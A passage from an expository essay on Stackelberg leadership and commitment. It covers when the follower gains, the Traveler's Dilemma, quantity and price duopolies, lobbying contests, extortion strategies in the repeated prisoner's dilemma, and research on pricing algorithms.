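With *d* = 0, the follower earns more than the leader. Since the game is symmetric, she would get only 2.5 by leading, so she prefers to follow. With *d* = 1, the two players do equally well. With *d* = 2, she breaks even and he takes the whole surplus. With *d* = 4, she loses 1, which leaves her at her security level, while he gains 1/2. Her payoff falls without limit as *d* increases and rises without limit as *d* becomes more negative, because a negative *d* makes High a benefit to the other player. The leader's mixture, her reply and his payoff are the same for every *d*.

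A leader who maximizes his own payoff therefore has no reason to find out what *d* is. An observer who knew every choice both players would make, with or without a leader, still couldn't tell whether leadership helps the follower. The observer would also have to measure how the leader's actions affect the follower when her own action stays the same.

When *d* is between 1 and 2, the follower gets at least her Nash payoff but no more than the leader. Von Stengel's result on symmetric duopolies rules out this outcome under certain conditions. One condition is that a player's payoff either always rises or always falls as the opponent's choice increases. This requires choices that can be ordered from low to high, and mixtures of three actions have no such order.

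### The Traveler's Dilemma

The leader's gain has been modest in the examples so far, but in the Traveler's Dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, leadership makes both players almost fifty times better off. An airline has lost two travelers' identical antiques and asks each traveler separately to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, both travelers get that amount. Otherwise, the traveler who claimed less gets the lower claim plus $2, and the other gets the lower claim minus $2.

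If one traveler claims 100, the other can get 101 by claiming 99. But the first can anticipate this and claim 98, and so on down to 2. In the only Nash equilibrium, both claim 2 and get 2, which is also each traveler's security level. A mediator who gives each traveler a private recommendation cannot help, because both claiming 2 is also the only correlated equilibrium.

Now let one traveler lead. If he can commit only to a single claim, he claims 100 and the follower claims 99. She gets 101 and he gets 97. If he can commit to a mixture, Leonardos and Melolidakis show that he should claim 100, 99 or 97 with probability 1/3 each. The follower replies with 99. Their payoffs in the three cases are:

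| Leader's claim | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 | 101 |
| 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 97 | 99 | 95 |
| **Average** | **98⅓** | **98⅓** |

Each gains 96⅓, so the follower's share is one half. As in the quality game, the finer commitment moves money from the follower to the leader and shrinks the total. Compared with a commitment to 100, he gains 1⅓ and she loses 2⅔. These changes hardly matter here, because the travelers' common interest in high claims is much larger than the few dollars they compete for. The usual problem with ties is also mild, since claims of 98 and 97 would also give her 98⅓, but he would still get 95⅔ if she chose 97.

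The follower gains because a leader who has committed to a high claim can no longer undercut her, so she can safely claim 99. Without a leader, neither traveler can rely on the other to keep their claim high.

Leadership does not solve every problem of this kind. If the only possible claims are 2 and 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each player would get 3 if both claimed 3, but each does better by claiming 2 whatever the other does. The follower claims 2 after any commitment, so the leader gains nothing by being generous and can do no better than claim 2 himself. With claims from 2 to 5, generosity does change her reply. If he claims 5, 4 or 2 with equal probability, 4 is one of her best replies, and if she chooses it, each gets 3⅓ on average.

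Leonardos and Melolidakis regard the leadership outcome as a more acceptable solution than the Nash equilibrium, partly because people in experiments make claims much closer to it. This is weak evidence about leadership, since people may claim high amounts for other reasons, such as expecting the other traveler to do so too. A mediator could also produce high payoffs by picking either 100 for both travelers or 98 for both, with equal probability, and having them decide whether to obey before they hear the number. Obeying gives each traveler 99 on average, slightly more than either would get under a leader, and neither can do better by refusing.

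### Larger games

Leonardos and Melolidakis left open when the follower gains or loses in games with more than two actions per player, and no general answer seems to have appeared since. Linear programming can answer the question for any particular game, but there is no simple test like the one for two-by-two games.

The two-by-two conditions do not carry over directly. Here is another of their examples, with a third action for the follower.

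| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, −2 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 3 | 4, −2 | −1, 2 |

Neither of the leader's actions is dominated, because Bottom is better against Middle and Top is better against Left and Right. In a two-by-two game, this would mean that the follower gets one of her Nash payoffs. Here the only Nash equilibrium is Top-Right, where both players get 0. But the leader commits to Bottom with probability 2/3 and the follower replies Left, which gives him 5/3 and her 4/3. In this case, we can fix the problem by removing Middle, which the follower never plays because Right is always better for her. Bottom is then dominated again.

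The security-level condition is harder to fix. Suppose the leader in the invented three-by-three game with *d* = 0, where the follower's payoff rises from 2 to 3, has a fourth action, sabotage, which loses him 10 and leaves her with 0 whatever she does. Her security level drops from 2 to 0, so all three conditions now hold, but he has no reason to use sabotage and she still gains 1. A leader with only two actions can threaten her only with actions that matter for the outcome, but when he has more, her security level can be low because of an action he would never use.

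Most progress has been in special classes of games. In the Colonel Blotto game, two players divide their budgets among several battlefields. In the lottery version, a player's chance of winning a battlefield grows with their share of the spending there. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the leadership outcome to coincide with the Nash equilibrium. It also includes an example in which the follower gains from the leader's best commitment.

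Work on general finite games has concentrated on the leader. Bulinski and colleagues, for example, studied followers who care only about whether their payoff reaches a threshold. Earlier researchers had conjectured that the leader never does worse against such a follower than against an ordinary one. Bulinski and colleagues found counterexamples, although the conjecture holds when the leader's best commitment against the ordinary follower is a single action.

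As a rough model of players with unrelated interests, suppose each player has *n* actions and every payoff is an independent random number between 0 and 1. If the leader commits to a single action, the follower picks the best of her *n* payoffs in that row, which averages *n*/(*n* + 1), or about 0.91 with ten actions. The leader chose the row for his own benefit, so on average it is no better or worse for her than any other row. The same is true at a Nash equilibrium in single actions, so her average payoff there is the same. If leadership moves the players from that equilibrium to a different row, she is as likely to gain as to lose.

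## When is it better to move second in a contest over quantities, prices or effort?

In games with a few actions, the leader often has to randomize to compromise between his options. Firms that choose a quantity or a price don't need to, because they can pick any value in a range, and the other firm normally has a single best reply to each value. The follower's payoff then depends on which way the leader moves from his Nash choice and whether a move in that direction helps or hurts her.

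### Two markets with opposite results

Suppose two firms make the same product at zero cost, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity they sell. If the rival sells *q'*, a firm's best reply is to sell (12 − *q'*)/2. When the firms choose simultaneously, each sells 4 at a price of 4 and earns 16.

If one firm leads and sells *q*, the other replies with (12 − *q*)/2. The price is then also (12 − *q*)/2, so the leader earns *q*(12 − *q*)/2, which is highest at *q* = 6. The follower then sells 3, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9. The leader gains 2 and the follower loses 7, so the surplus from leadership is −5.

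In the other market, the firms sell similar but not identical products and choose prices. A firm that charges *p* sells 12 − 2*p* + *p'* units, where *p'* is the rival's price, and costs are again zero. The best reply is (12 + *p'*)/4. When the firms choose simultaneously, each charges 4, sells 8 units and earns 32. A leader who takes the follower's reply into account earns *p*(15 − 1.75*p*), so the leader charges about 4.29 and the follower about 4.07. The leader then earns 32.14 and the follower 33.15. Both earn more than they do when choosing simultaneously, but the follower gets 89 percent of the combined gain.

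The leader in the quantity market sells more because the follower responds by selling less, which limits the fall in price. The price still falls, which hurts her. The leader in the price market raises his price because the follower responds by raising hers. If she had stayed at 4, his higher price would have reduced his profit by 0.16. Her small increase adds 0.31 to it, so his net gain is 0.14 (the figures are rounded). She gains much more because each customer who switches from him to her pays her about 4, and she can still charge less than he does.

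Quantities in this example are strategic substitutes, so a firm's best reply falls as the other produces more. Prices are strategic complements, so a firm's best reply rises as the other raises its price. In 1985 Esther Gal-Or showed that with two identical players, the leader earns more than the follower if the follower's best reply slopes down, and less if it slopes up. Dowrick (1986), in *von Stackelberg and Cournot Duopoly*, concluded that each firm wants to lead if best replies slope down, but wants the other to lead if they slope up and the firms have similar profit functions.

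Even with the same products, whether a firm gains by following can depend on whether firms choose prices or quantities. If the firms in the earlier price market keep the same customers and costs, but each commits to a quantity and accepts whatever price sells it, each firm's Nash profit is 34.56. When one firm leads, it earns 34.71 and the follower earns 33.34, so the follower now earns less than its Nash profit.

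These results assume that both firms know the demand. Gal-Or (1987), in *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information*, studied quantity leaders whose output reveals what they know about demand. The leader cuts output to make demand look weak, and in a wide range of cases the follower earns more than the leader.

### The slope is only half of the rule

A leader moves in whichever direction brings him a better reply, so we also need to know whether each player likes or dislikes the other doing more. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions*, combined these two facts. They assume that each player's payoff always rises or always falls with the other's action, and that each version of the game has a single equilibrium. The follower's result then depends on the slope of her best reply at the Nash equilibrium:

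| Follower's best reply | Both like, or both dislike, the other doing more | One likes it and the other dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Slopes up** | Follower gains | Follower loses |
| **Slopes down** | Follower loses | Follower gains |

For example, two neighbors might each pay toward a shared road. Each benefits from the other's contribution, but pays less if the other pays more. The leader therefore commits to a small contribution, and the follower has to make up part of the difference. By contrast, two hostile countries dislike each other's weapons, and each arms more if the other does. The leader therefore commits to fewer weapons, the follower also cuts back, and both gain.

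The right-hand column covers less usual pairings. Suppose that in the price market one firm sets a price and the other a quantity. A higher rival quantity hurts the price setter, while a higher rival price helps the quantity setter. The price setter's best reply slopes down, and following raises its profit from 31.95 to 33.34. The quantity setter's best reply slopes up, and following lowers its profit from 34.51 to 33.15.

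To predict who moves first from the slopes of the best replies, we also need each player's payoff to move in only one direction as the other's action increases. *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Games* (Amir, 1995) gives a counterexample to the earlier belief that the slopes were enough.

### In symmetric games the follower never lands in between

In both markets, the follower earned either less than her Nash payoff or more than the leader. Von Stengel proved that this is no accident. His theorem makes three assumptions:

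- The game is symmetric, so each player faces the same choices and payoffs.
- It has exactly one symmetric Nash equilibrium.
- When a player uses her best reply, her payoff either always rises or always falls as the other's choice increases.

The follower's payoff is then either higher than the leader's or lower than in the simultaneous game. Since the game is symmetric, the follower would get the leader's payoff if she led, so whenever she does better than in the simultaneous game, she also does better than she would by leading.

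This proof assumes that players choose from an interval and that each has a single best reply, which changes continuously with the other's choice. Let *B*(*z*) be a player's payoff from her best reply to *z*. Let *N* be each player's choice in the symmetric equilibrium, *L* the leader's commitment and *F* the follower's reply to it.

1. Assume that *B* rises with *z*, as it does with prices. If it falls, as it does with quantities, count each choice as a negative number, and the same argument applies.
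2. The follower gets *B*(*L*), because *F* is her best reply to *L*. The leader gets at most *B*(*F*), because *L* may not be his best reply to *F*.
3. *N* is the only choice that is a best reply to itself. The best reply to the highest available choice cannot be above that choice. So for every choice above *N*, the best reply lies below the choice, since otherwise the best-reply curve would have to cross the diagonal a second time.
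4. If *L* is above *N*, the follower gets more than *B*(*N*), her Nash payoff. By step 3, *F* is below *L*, so *B*(*F*) is less than *B*(*L*) and the leader gets less than the follower.
5. If *L* is below *N*, the follower gets *B*(*L*), which is less than her Nash payoff.

If the leader's best commitment happens to be *N*, leadership changes nothing and all the payoffs are equal.

This argument does not depend on the slope of the best reply, so the theorem also covers games in which the best reply rises over part of the range and falls over the rest. *Endogenous price leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 2004) gives a similar chain of inequalities for identical price-setting firms, but that chain relies on a best reply that rises less than one for one.

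Each assumption matters. The third, for example, requires that strategies can be ordered from low to high. Mixtures of three actions have no such order, which is why the three-by-three game with the side effect *d* could give its follower a modest gain.

Whether a firm prefers to move second also depends on how its costs compare with its rival's. If one firm in the price market has a cost of 8 per unit and the other has a cost of zero, the low-cost firm earns 51.34 in the simultaneous game, 51.44 by following and 51.57 by leading. Amir and Stepanova (2006), in *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly*, showed under general demand that a firm with a large enough cost advantage prefers to lead. In this example, the rival's cost must exceed about 7.24 for the low-cost firm to prefer leading. The range is narrow because at 8.57 the rival can no longer make a profit by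 leading.

### A contest where the weaker side should lead

In a contest, players spend effort to win a prize and do not get the effort back. Examples include lobbying, lawsuits and research races. Suppose two companies lobby for a license that is worth $900,000 to one and $600,000 to the other. Each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending.

If a company values the license at *V* and its rival spends *x*, the company's best reply is to spend √(*Vx*) − *x*. When the rival spends very little, a small outlay nearly secures the license. The best reply rises with the rival's spending until the rival spends a quarter of *V*, then falls because the fight gets too expensive.

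The possible results are:

| Timing | Favorite spends | Underdog spends | Favorite's payoff | Underdog's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 216 | 144 | 324 | 96 |
| Favorite leads | 337.5 | 112.5 | 337.5 | 37.5 |
| Underdog leads | 200 | 100 | 400 | 100 |

Baik and Shogren (2008), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, define the favorite as the player whose chance of winning exceeds one half at the Nash equilibrium. Here that is the company with the $900 valuation, which wins 60 percent of the time. The favorite's best reply rises until the underdog spends $225, so it is still rising at the equilibrium, where the underdog spends $144. The underdog's best reply starts to fall once the favorite spends more than $150, so it is already falling when the favorite spends its equilibrium amount of $216.

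A favorite who leads therefore spends more than it would if both players moved at once, to discourage the underdog. Avinash Dixit described this overcommitment in 1987. It gains the favorite 13.5 and costs the underdog 58.5. An underdog who leads spends less, because the favorite will then spend less too. The underdog's chance of winning drops from 40 to 33 percent, but it saves enough to come out 4 ahead. The favorite gains 76, which is 95 percent of their combined gain.

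Both companies prefer this order to either of the others. In the early 1990s, Baik and Shogren and, independently, Wolfgang Leininger studied contests in which the players first choose when to move and then choose their effort. They found that the underdog always goes first and the favorite waits. *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994) notes that total spending in Leininger's contest is also lower than with simultaneous moves. In the license example, it falls from 360 to 300, but rises to 450 if the favorite leads.

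If both companies valued the license at $600, each would spend $150 in the simultaneous game, which is also the turning point of both best replies. A slightly higher or lower commitment would barely change the rival's spending, so the leader also commits to $150. Each company gets $150 whatever the timing, which is the case in von Stengel's theorem where leadership changes nothing.

The agreement about who leads depends on the prize being fixed. In that case, whatever raises one player's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount, so if one player's best reply slopes up at the equilibrium, the other's slopes down. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models*, considered fights that also shrink the prize, as when two groups divert workers from farming to fighting over the harvest. Each player's effort then reduces what both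 can win, and both best replies can slope the same way.

In one of their examples, each player has 10 units of a resource to divide between production and fighting. One player, the underdog, gives up twice as much production per unit of fighting as the other, the favorite. The payoffs are 1.95 for the underdog and 3.08 for the favorite if they move simultaneously, 2.00 and 3.81 if the underdog leads, and 2.40 and 3.13 if the favorite leads. Both gain from either order, but the follower gets at least nine tenths of the surplus, so each would like the other to go first, as the firms in the price market would.

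In the model, the favorite can also lead, or neither player can. So before advising the weaker side to move first, we would need to know how much of the damage from fighting falls on both sides. The underdog's gain was small even in the fixed-prize example, and a modest fixed cost of moving early would eliminate it.

### Who would choose to lead?

So far the rules of the game have assigned the roles. Von Stengel points out that if players choose their own roles in the symmetric games his theorem covers, their preferences conflict, because either both want to move first or both want to move second. Von Stackelberg had raised the same problem in 1934 and concluded that theory could not generally predict which firm would become the leader.

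In 1990 Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky proposed two ways to model how firms choose when to move. In one, each firm makes a binding announcement that it will act early or late. If both announce the same time, they play the simultaneous game. In the quantity market, a firm does better by announcing "early" whatever its rival does. It earns 16 instead of 9 if the rival is early, and 18 instead of 16 if the rival is late. Both firms should therefore announce "early", and neither leads. In the laboratory, however, Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, found that many subjects chose to wait. In the price market, each firm does better by moving at a different time from its rival. Either firm can end up as leader, and the model doesn't determine which.

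In Hamilton and Slutsky's other model, a firm that wants to move early must commit to a quantity without knowing whether its rival is doing the same. This is risky because if both firms in the quantity market commit to the leader's quantity of 6, the price falls to zero and both earn nothing. Schelling had already described this danger. Either firm can lead in equilibrium, but there is also an equilibrium in which both commit early to 4. Waiting is never worse than committing to 4 and is sometimes better, so Hamilton and Slutsky expected one firm to lead.

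Van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, asked which of two firms would lead if their costs differ. They used risk dominance, a criterion from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten for choosing between two equilibria. It favors the equilibrium that is less risky to play when players are unsure which one the other has in mind.

Suppose one firm in the quantity market has a cost of 2 per unit and the other has none. Each can either commit to its leader quantity or wait.

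| | Low-cost firm commits | Low-cost firm waits |
|---|---|---|
| **High-cost firm commits** | −4, 7 | 8, 16 |
| **High-cost firm waits** | 2.25, 24.5 | 7.11, 21.78 |

In a two-by-two game like this, we multiply what each firm would lose by abandoning an equilibrium on its own, and the equilibrium with the larger product is less risky. When the low-cost firm leads, it would lose 2.72 by waiting, and the high-cost firm would lose 6.25 by committing as well, so the product is 17. When the high-cost firm leads, it would lose 0.89 by waiting, and the low-cost firm would lose 9 by committing as well, so the product is 8. The less risky equilibrium is therefore the one in which the low-cost firm leads, because that firm has more to gain from commitment and can better withstand a clash in which both firms commit.

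Firms can commit to any quantity, so considering only the quantity a leader would choose can give the wrong answer. Van Damme and Hurkens therefore analyzed the game with all quantities allowed and found that the low-cost firm still leads.

Their later article on prices reaches the same answer for a different reason. Both firms now prefer to follow, but the high-cost firm gains more from following, so it finds waiting attractive whenever the low-cost firm does. The low-cost firm therefore leads, and the less efficient firm gets the better role. This order also gives the two firms the highest total profit. The two-by-two shortcut would have given the wrong answer in this game.

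Amir and Stepanova also find that the low-cost firm leads in the linear price market. If the cost gap is very large, both firms prefer this order. With costs of 0 and 8, for example, the low-cost firm prefers to lead, and the high-cost firm earns 0.26 by following and 0.14 by leading.

Risk dominance is a theory of how careful reasoners would resolve their uncertainty, but real firms may resolve it in other ways, such as by habit or size. Van Damme and Hurkens quote Jesse Markham's 1951 observation that in many industries the price leader is often, but not always, the largest firm. That fits the prediction if large firms tend to have lower costs, but it also fits several other explanations.

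### The customers are not at the table

The surplus from leadership includes only the two players' payoffs, but both markets also have customers. Economists measure the customers' gain by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay.

| Market | Timing | Total profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Simultaneous | 32 | 32 |
| Quantities | One firm leads | 27 | 40.5 |
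| Prices | Simultaneous | 64 | 64 |
| Prices | One firm leads | 65.3 | 61.2 |

A quantity leader hurts the follower but helps customers, because total output rises from 8 to 9 and the price falls. Customers gain 8.5, more than the firms' combined loss. A price leader makes both firms better off by raising both prices. Customers lose 2.8, more than twice what the firms gain. Van Damme and Hurkens note that writers on price leadership traditionally saw it as a possible antitrust concern for this reason.

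When firms can announce their timing in advance, they choose the order that is worse for customers, whether they compete on quantity or price. Firms that set quantities both move early, so customers pay more than they would if one firm led. Firms that set prices move one after the other, and customers pay more than they would if the firms chose simultaneously.

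## How much more can a leader take by committing to a rule instead of an action?

A firm that commits to a price keeps that price whatever its rival does next. It could instead commit to a rule, such as always charging a dollar less than the rival. The leader first fixes a rule that assigns a leader action to each possible follower action. The follower learns the rule and acts, and the leader then takes the action the rule assigns. Control theorists call this a reverse Stackelberg game. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023), a machine steered people this way. The paper describes the method as designing an incentive that brings the other player to the leader's preferred outcome.

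Committing to a rule is often much better for the leader than committing to an action or a mixture, and it is never worse, because he can always choose a rule that ignores what the follower does.

### A promise and a threat

A leader gains nothing in a prisoner's dilemma by committing to an action or a mixture, as the Traveler's Dilemma with two claims showed. In the version below, the leader picks the row and his payoff is listed first.

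| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without a rule, both players defect and get 1, which is also their Nash payoff and security level.

Now suppose the leader commits to cooperating if the follower cooperates and defecting if she defects. The follower gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she cooperates. Each player gains 2, so the follower's share of the surplus is one half.

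The leader can promise less. If he cooperates with probability *p* when the follower does, she expects 3*p* from cooperating and still gets 1 from defecting, so *p* only has to be slightly above 1/3 for her to cooperate. At *p* = 0.34 she gets 1.02, which is 0.02 above her security level, and he gets 0.34 × 3 + 0.66 × 5 = 4.32, a gain of more than 3.

The same method works in any finite game. For each action the leader doesn't want, he threatens the reply that hurts the follower most. If she disobeys, she gets at most the largest of these worst-case payoffs, so he only has to promise her slightly more than that for the action he wants.

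Committing to a rule can leave the follower below her security level. In Conitzer's table, the follower is the column player, and she can guarantee herself 0.5 by tossing a coin because the row player cannot see how it lands. A rule removes that guarantee because it responds to the action she actually takes. The row player can commit to playing Down if she plays Left, which gives her 0, and to playing Up 99 percent of the time if she plays Right, which gives her 0.01. So she plays Right, and he gets 2.99.

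| Leader in Conitzer's table commits to | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (simultaneous play) | 1 | 1 |
| An action | 2 | 1 |
| A mixture | almost 2.5 | just over 0.5 |
| A rule | almost 3 | just over 0 |

In the quantity market, where the price is 12 minus total sales, a leader that commits to a quantity earns 18 and leaves its rival 9. Suppose it instead threatens to sell 12 units unless the rival sells only 0.01, which would drive the price to zero if carried out. If the rival obeys, the leader sells 5.99 at a price of 6 and earns 35.94, while the rival earns 0.06. The rule also reduces buyers' surplus to 18, less than half of what they get when the leader commits to a quantity.

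### Why would the follower believe it?

The leader will often wish he could break his rule. If the rival in the quantity market sold 4 units anyway, carrying out the threat would earn the leader nothing, while selling 4 himself would earn him 16. In the prisoner's dilemma he would willingly carry out the threat, since he prefers to defect, but once the follower has cooperated he would rather defect than keep his promise. He has to keep the promise every time it works, whereas he never has to carry out a threat that works.

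Committing to a rule works only if the leader can see what the follower did, the follower knows or learns the rule, and the leader cannot override it at the last moment. A contract can bind him this way, and so can a machine he cannot quickly reprogram. Repeating the game also helps with the timing, because he can respond in the next round to what she did in this one.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

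Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, studied rules that depend only on the previous round. Such a "memory-one" rule consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of that round. They found that some of these rules force the long-run average payoffs to satisfy

leader − *P* = χ(follower − *P*),

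whatever the follower does. Here *P* is the payoff from mutual defection, which is 1 in the table above, and χ is the extortion factor. With χ = 3, the leader's gain over mutual defection is always three times the follower's. One rule that achieves this is:

| Last round | Leader's payoff − 1 | Follower's payoff − 1 | First number − 3 × second | Leader cooperates next with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
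| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 |
| Only the leader cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 |
| Only the follower cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson prove the result with determinants, but a shorter argument also works. The rule changes the leader's probability of cooperating by 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. After mutual cooperation, for example, it falls from 1 (he has just cooperated) to 22/26. If only the follower cooperated, it rises from 0 to 7/26. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a probability can't rise or fall forever. The fourth column therefore averages zero too, which is the equation above with χ = 3.

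If the follower always cooperates, the leader cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds and defects in the rest. She gets 3 × 7/11 = 1.91 on average, and he gets 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73. Her other options are worse for both:

| Follower's strategy | Follower gets | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin each round | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 |

No other strategy would give her more than 1.91. The rule ties the two payoffs together, so she could only do better if he did too. When she always cooperates, every round is either mutual cooperation or one in which only he defects, and no other mix of the four cells is better for both players. A longer memory wouldn't help her either, because Press and Dyson show that against a memory-one rule, any strategy that uses more history gives the same scores as some strategy that uses less.

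The follower's share of the surplus is 1/(1 + χ), or one quarter at χ = 3, if we take permanent mutual defection as the Nash baseline. The repeated game also has other equilibria, including some with cooperation. As χ grows, the leader's payoff approaches 4.33 and the follower's approaches 1, the same limits as under the harshest rule in the one-round game. The surplus shrinks from 4 at χ = 1 toward 3.33.

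The follower can end up cooperating without understanding any of this. Press and Dyson simulated followers who made small changes to their strategies whenever this raised their scores. With χ = 5, every run they show ended with the leader at 3.94 and the follower at 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens.

### A follower who can also commit

The argument depends on the leader's rule being fixed. If he might still change it, the follower can refuse to cooperate until he offers better terms. At χ = 3, she loses 0.91 a round by refusing and he loses 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this situation to the ultimatum game, but note that refusing is pointless if the leader has started the program and "gone to lunch". Experimenters have since tested whether people facing extortion programs refuse to cooperate.

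A follower does much better if she can commit first. Suppose she commits to tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the leader's last move. This rule forces the two players' long-run payoffs to be equal. If the leader still used the extortion rule, his gain over 1 would have to be both equal to hers and three times as large, so both would get 1. He does better by always cooperating, which gives each of them 3.

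Two extortioners who meet also get only 1 each, which is a problem for extortion in a large population. Extortioners who could recognize each other might avoid this, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that the advantage would be short-lived, because opposing strategies would evolve to counteract the recognition.

### Software that replies faster than its rivals

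Online retailers commit to rules when they let software set their prices. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, point out that a retailer usually rewrites its software less often than the software changes prices, so between rewrites it is bound by a fixed rule. They collected hourly prices for allergy drugs at five large American retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. When a weekly retailer changed a price, the two fastest retailers changed their prices for the same product more often than usual over the next three days. The daily retailer charged about 10 percent more than the fastest one for identical products, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 percent more.

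Their model explains why a slow firm might charge more. Suppose each of two firms has no costs and sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price. If they choose prices simultaneously, each charges 1 and earns 1. Now one firm installs software that instantly sets the best reply to any price the other chooses. The slower firm has less reason to cut its price, because the software would cut its rival's price too. The slower firm charges 1.5 and earns 1.125, while its rival charges 1.25 and earns 1.5625. The slower firm gets only 18 percent of the surplus, measured as the firms' combined gain over simultaneous pricing.

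Fast software therefore lets a firm move second, which is the better role. The rule is also easy to believe, because the software only does what the firm would want to do at that moment anyway.

Buyers pay for these gains. In a version of the model that Brown and MacKay fitted to the five retailers, average prices were 5 percent higher than with simultaneous price setting, profits were 10 percent higher, and consumer surplus was 4 percent lower. These figures depend on the model being right about why prices differ. Brown and MacKay found that shipping and distribution costs were not a main cause of the price gaps, but they acknowledge that differences in demand could also contribute.

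### Speed combined with commitment

A fast firm can take more if it can also commit to a rule it would sometimes prefer to break. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, study a firm that chooses a target price for itself and another for its rival. If the rival charges its target price, the software does the same. If it charges anything else, the software makes its best reply to that price. The rival cares only about its current profit, which rules out ordinary collusion. In their main example, the firms are identical and the profits are:

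| What the software provides | Firm with software | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speed nor commitment | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Commitment only | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Speed only | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Both | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| *Comparison: full collusion* | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With both, the software charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15. Each would charge 1 in the simultaneous game and 2 under full collusion. If the rival disobeys, it can earn at most 0.76, by charging 1.14, which is the same as it earns by complying. It therefore complies, loses many customers to the other firm and keeps less than 3 percent of the surplus. Consumers are even worse off than under full collusion.

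The firm could make a harsher threat by programming its software to give the product away if the rival disobeys. The rival could then earn at most 0.33 by disobeying, and Brown and MacKay find that this kind of punishment lets the firm take more. A promise to match the rival's price is milder. When the software responds instantly, matching leads to the collusive price of 2, and each firm earns 1.

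The rival doesn't have to know about the rule. Brown and MacKay also consider a rival that experiments with its price and moves in whichever direction raises its profit. The software sets its firm's price at a fixed fraction of the rival's, so the rival gains fewer customers from a price cut than it otherwise would. The rival settles at a price of 1.73. The firm with software earns 1.07 and the rival earns 0.87, more than the 0.76 it gets when it understands the threat. A rival that moves in small steps needs a smooth rule to find the leader's target price, and a smooth rule takes less from the rival.

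### Committing to a way of learning

A firm can also commit to software that learns instead of specifying a response to each price. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) describes a result by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues about "no-regret" algorithms, which in the long run do about as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the leader uses any such algorithm and the follower approximately optimizes against it, prices end up above the competitive level.

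*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms that each choose only how fast their pricing software learns. Both programs start with mostly high prices and eventually reach the low, competitive price at any speed, so the firms care about what they earn along the way. In one example, both firms earn 8 if they charge the high price and lose 1 if they charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other loses 3. A firm therefore gains 1 by switching to the low price against a high-price rival and 2 against a low-price rival. When one firm's software cuts its price quickly, the rival gains more by cutting too, so high prices end sooner for both. If the rival's learning speed is 1, the firm's best choice is about 0.91.

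With strategic complements like these, there are equilibria in which both firms hold back their software, and buyers pay high prices for longer. With strategic substitutes, each firm always wants its software to learn faster.

### Pricing rules in the laboratory

The rules that experimenters have tested are much gentler than extortion. Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, ran markets of three firms with 309 participants. Each firm chose a high or a low price. If all three chose high, each earned 800, but a firm that undercut the other two earned 1,440 and left them with nothing. In some markets, a version of tit-for-tat made one firm's decisions. It started with the high price, then chose high with a probability equal to the fraction of its rivals that had done so in the previous round.

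Firms chose the high price 34 percent of the time in markets with the program and 19 percent in all-human markets when participants didn't know whether a program was present. The rates were 28 and 26 percent when they did know, a difference that was not statistically significant. The firm that used the program earned significantly less than its rivals, probably because the program sets high prices that rivals can undercut and punishes them only by copying what they do, so each firm would prefer that another adopt it first.

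In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 300 participants and offered 200 of them a program that colludes successfully with copies of itself. In one treatment, people who adopted the program had to follow it for a whole game, and in another they could override it. More people adopted it when they could override it, but adopting it then didn't commit them to its prices. By the last game, prices in both treatments were lower than in markets without the program. People had overridden its prices or undercut firms that used it, and adoption fell.

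When both sellers had to commit to a pricing rule, help choosing the same rule raised prices. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, studied 966 participants who competed in pairs. Each participant built a pricing rule that ran unchanged for 50 periods. Warnings about price wars raised prices, and prices were highest when participants also had a button that filled in tit-for-tat with the highest starting price. Access to a neutral chatbot adviser had no significant effect. When language models built the rules, reasoning models often chose tit-for-tat and reached higher prices than people did. Buyers always bought one unit per period, so every increase in the sellers' joint profit came from buyers.

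## How does the division change as the leader cares more about the follower?

So far, every leader has cared only about his own payoff. Suppose instead that he maximizes

his own payoff + λ × the follower's payoff.

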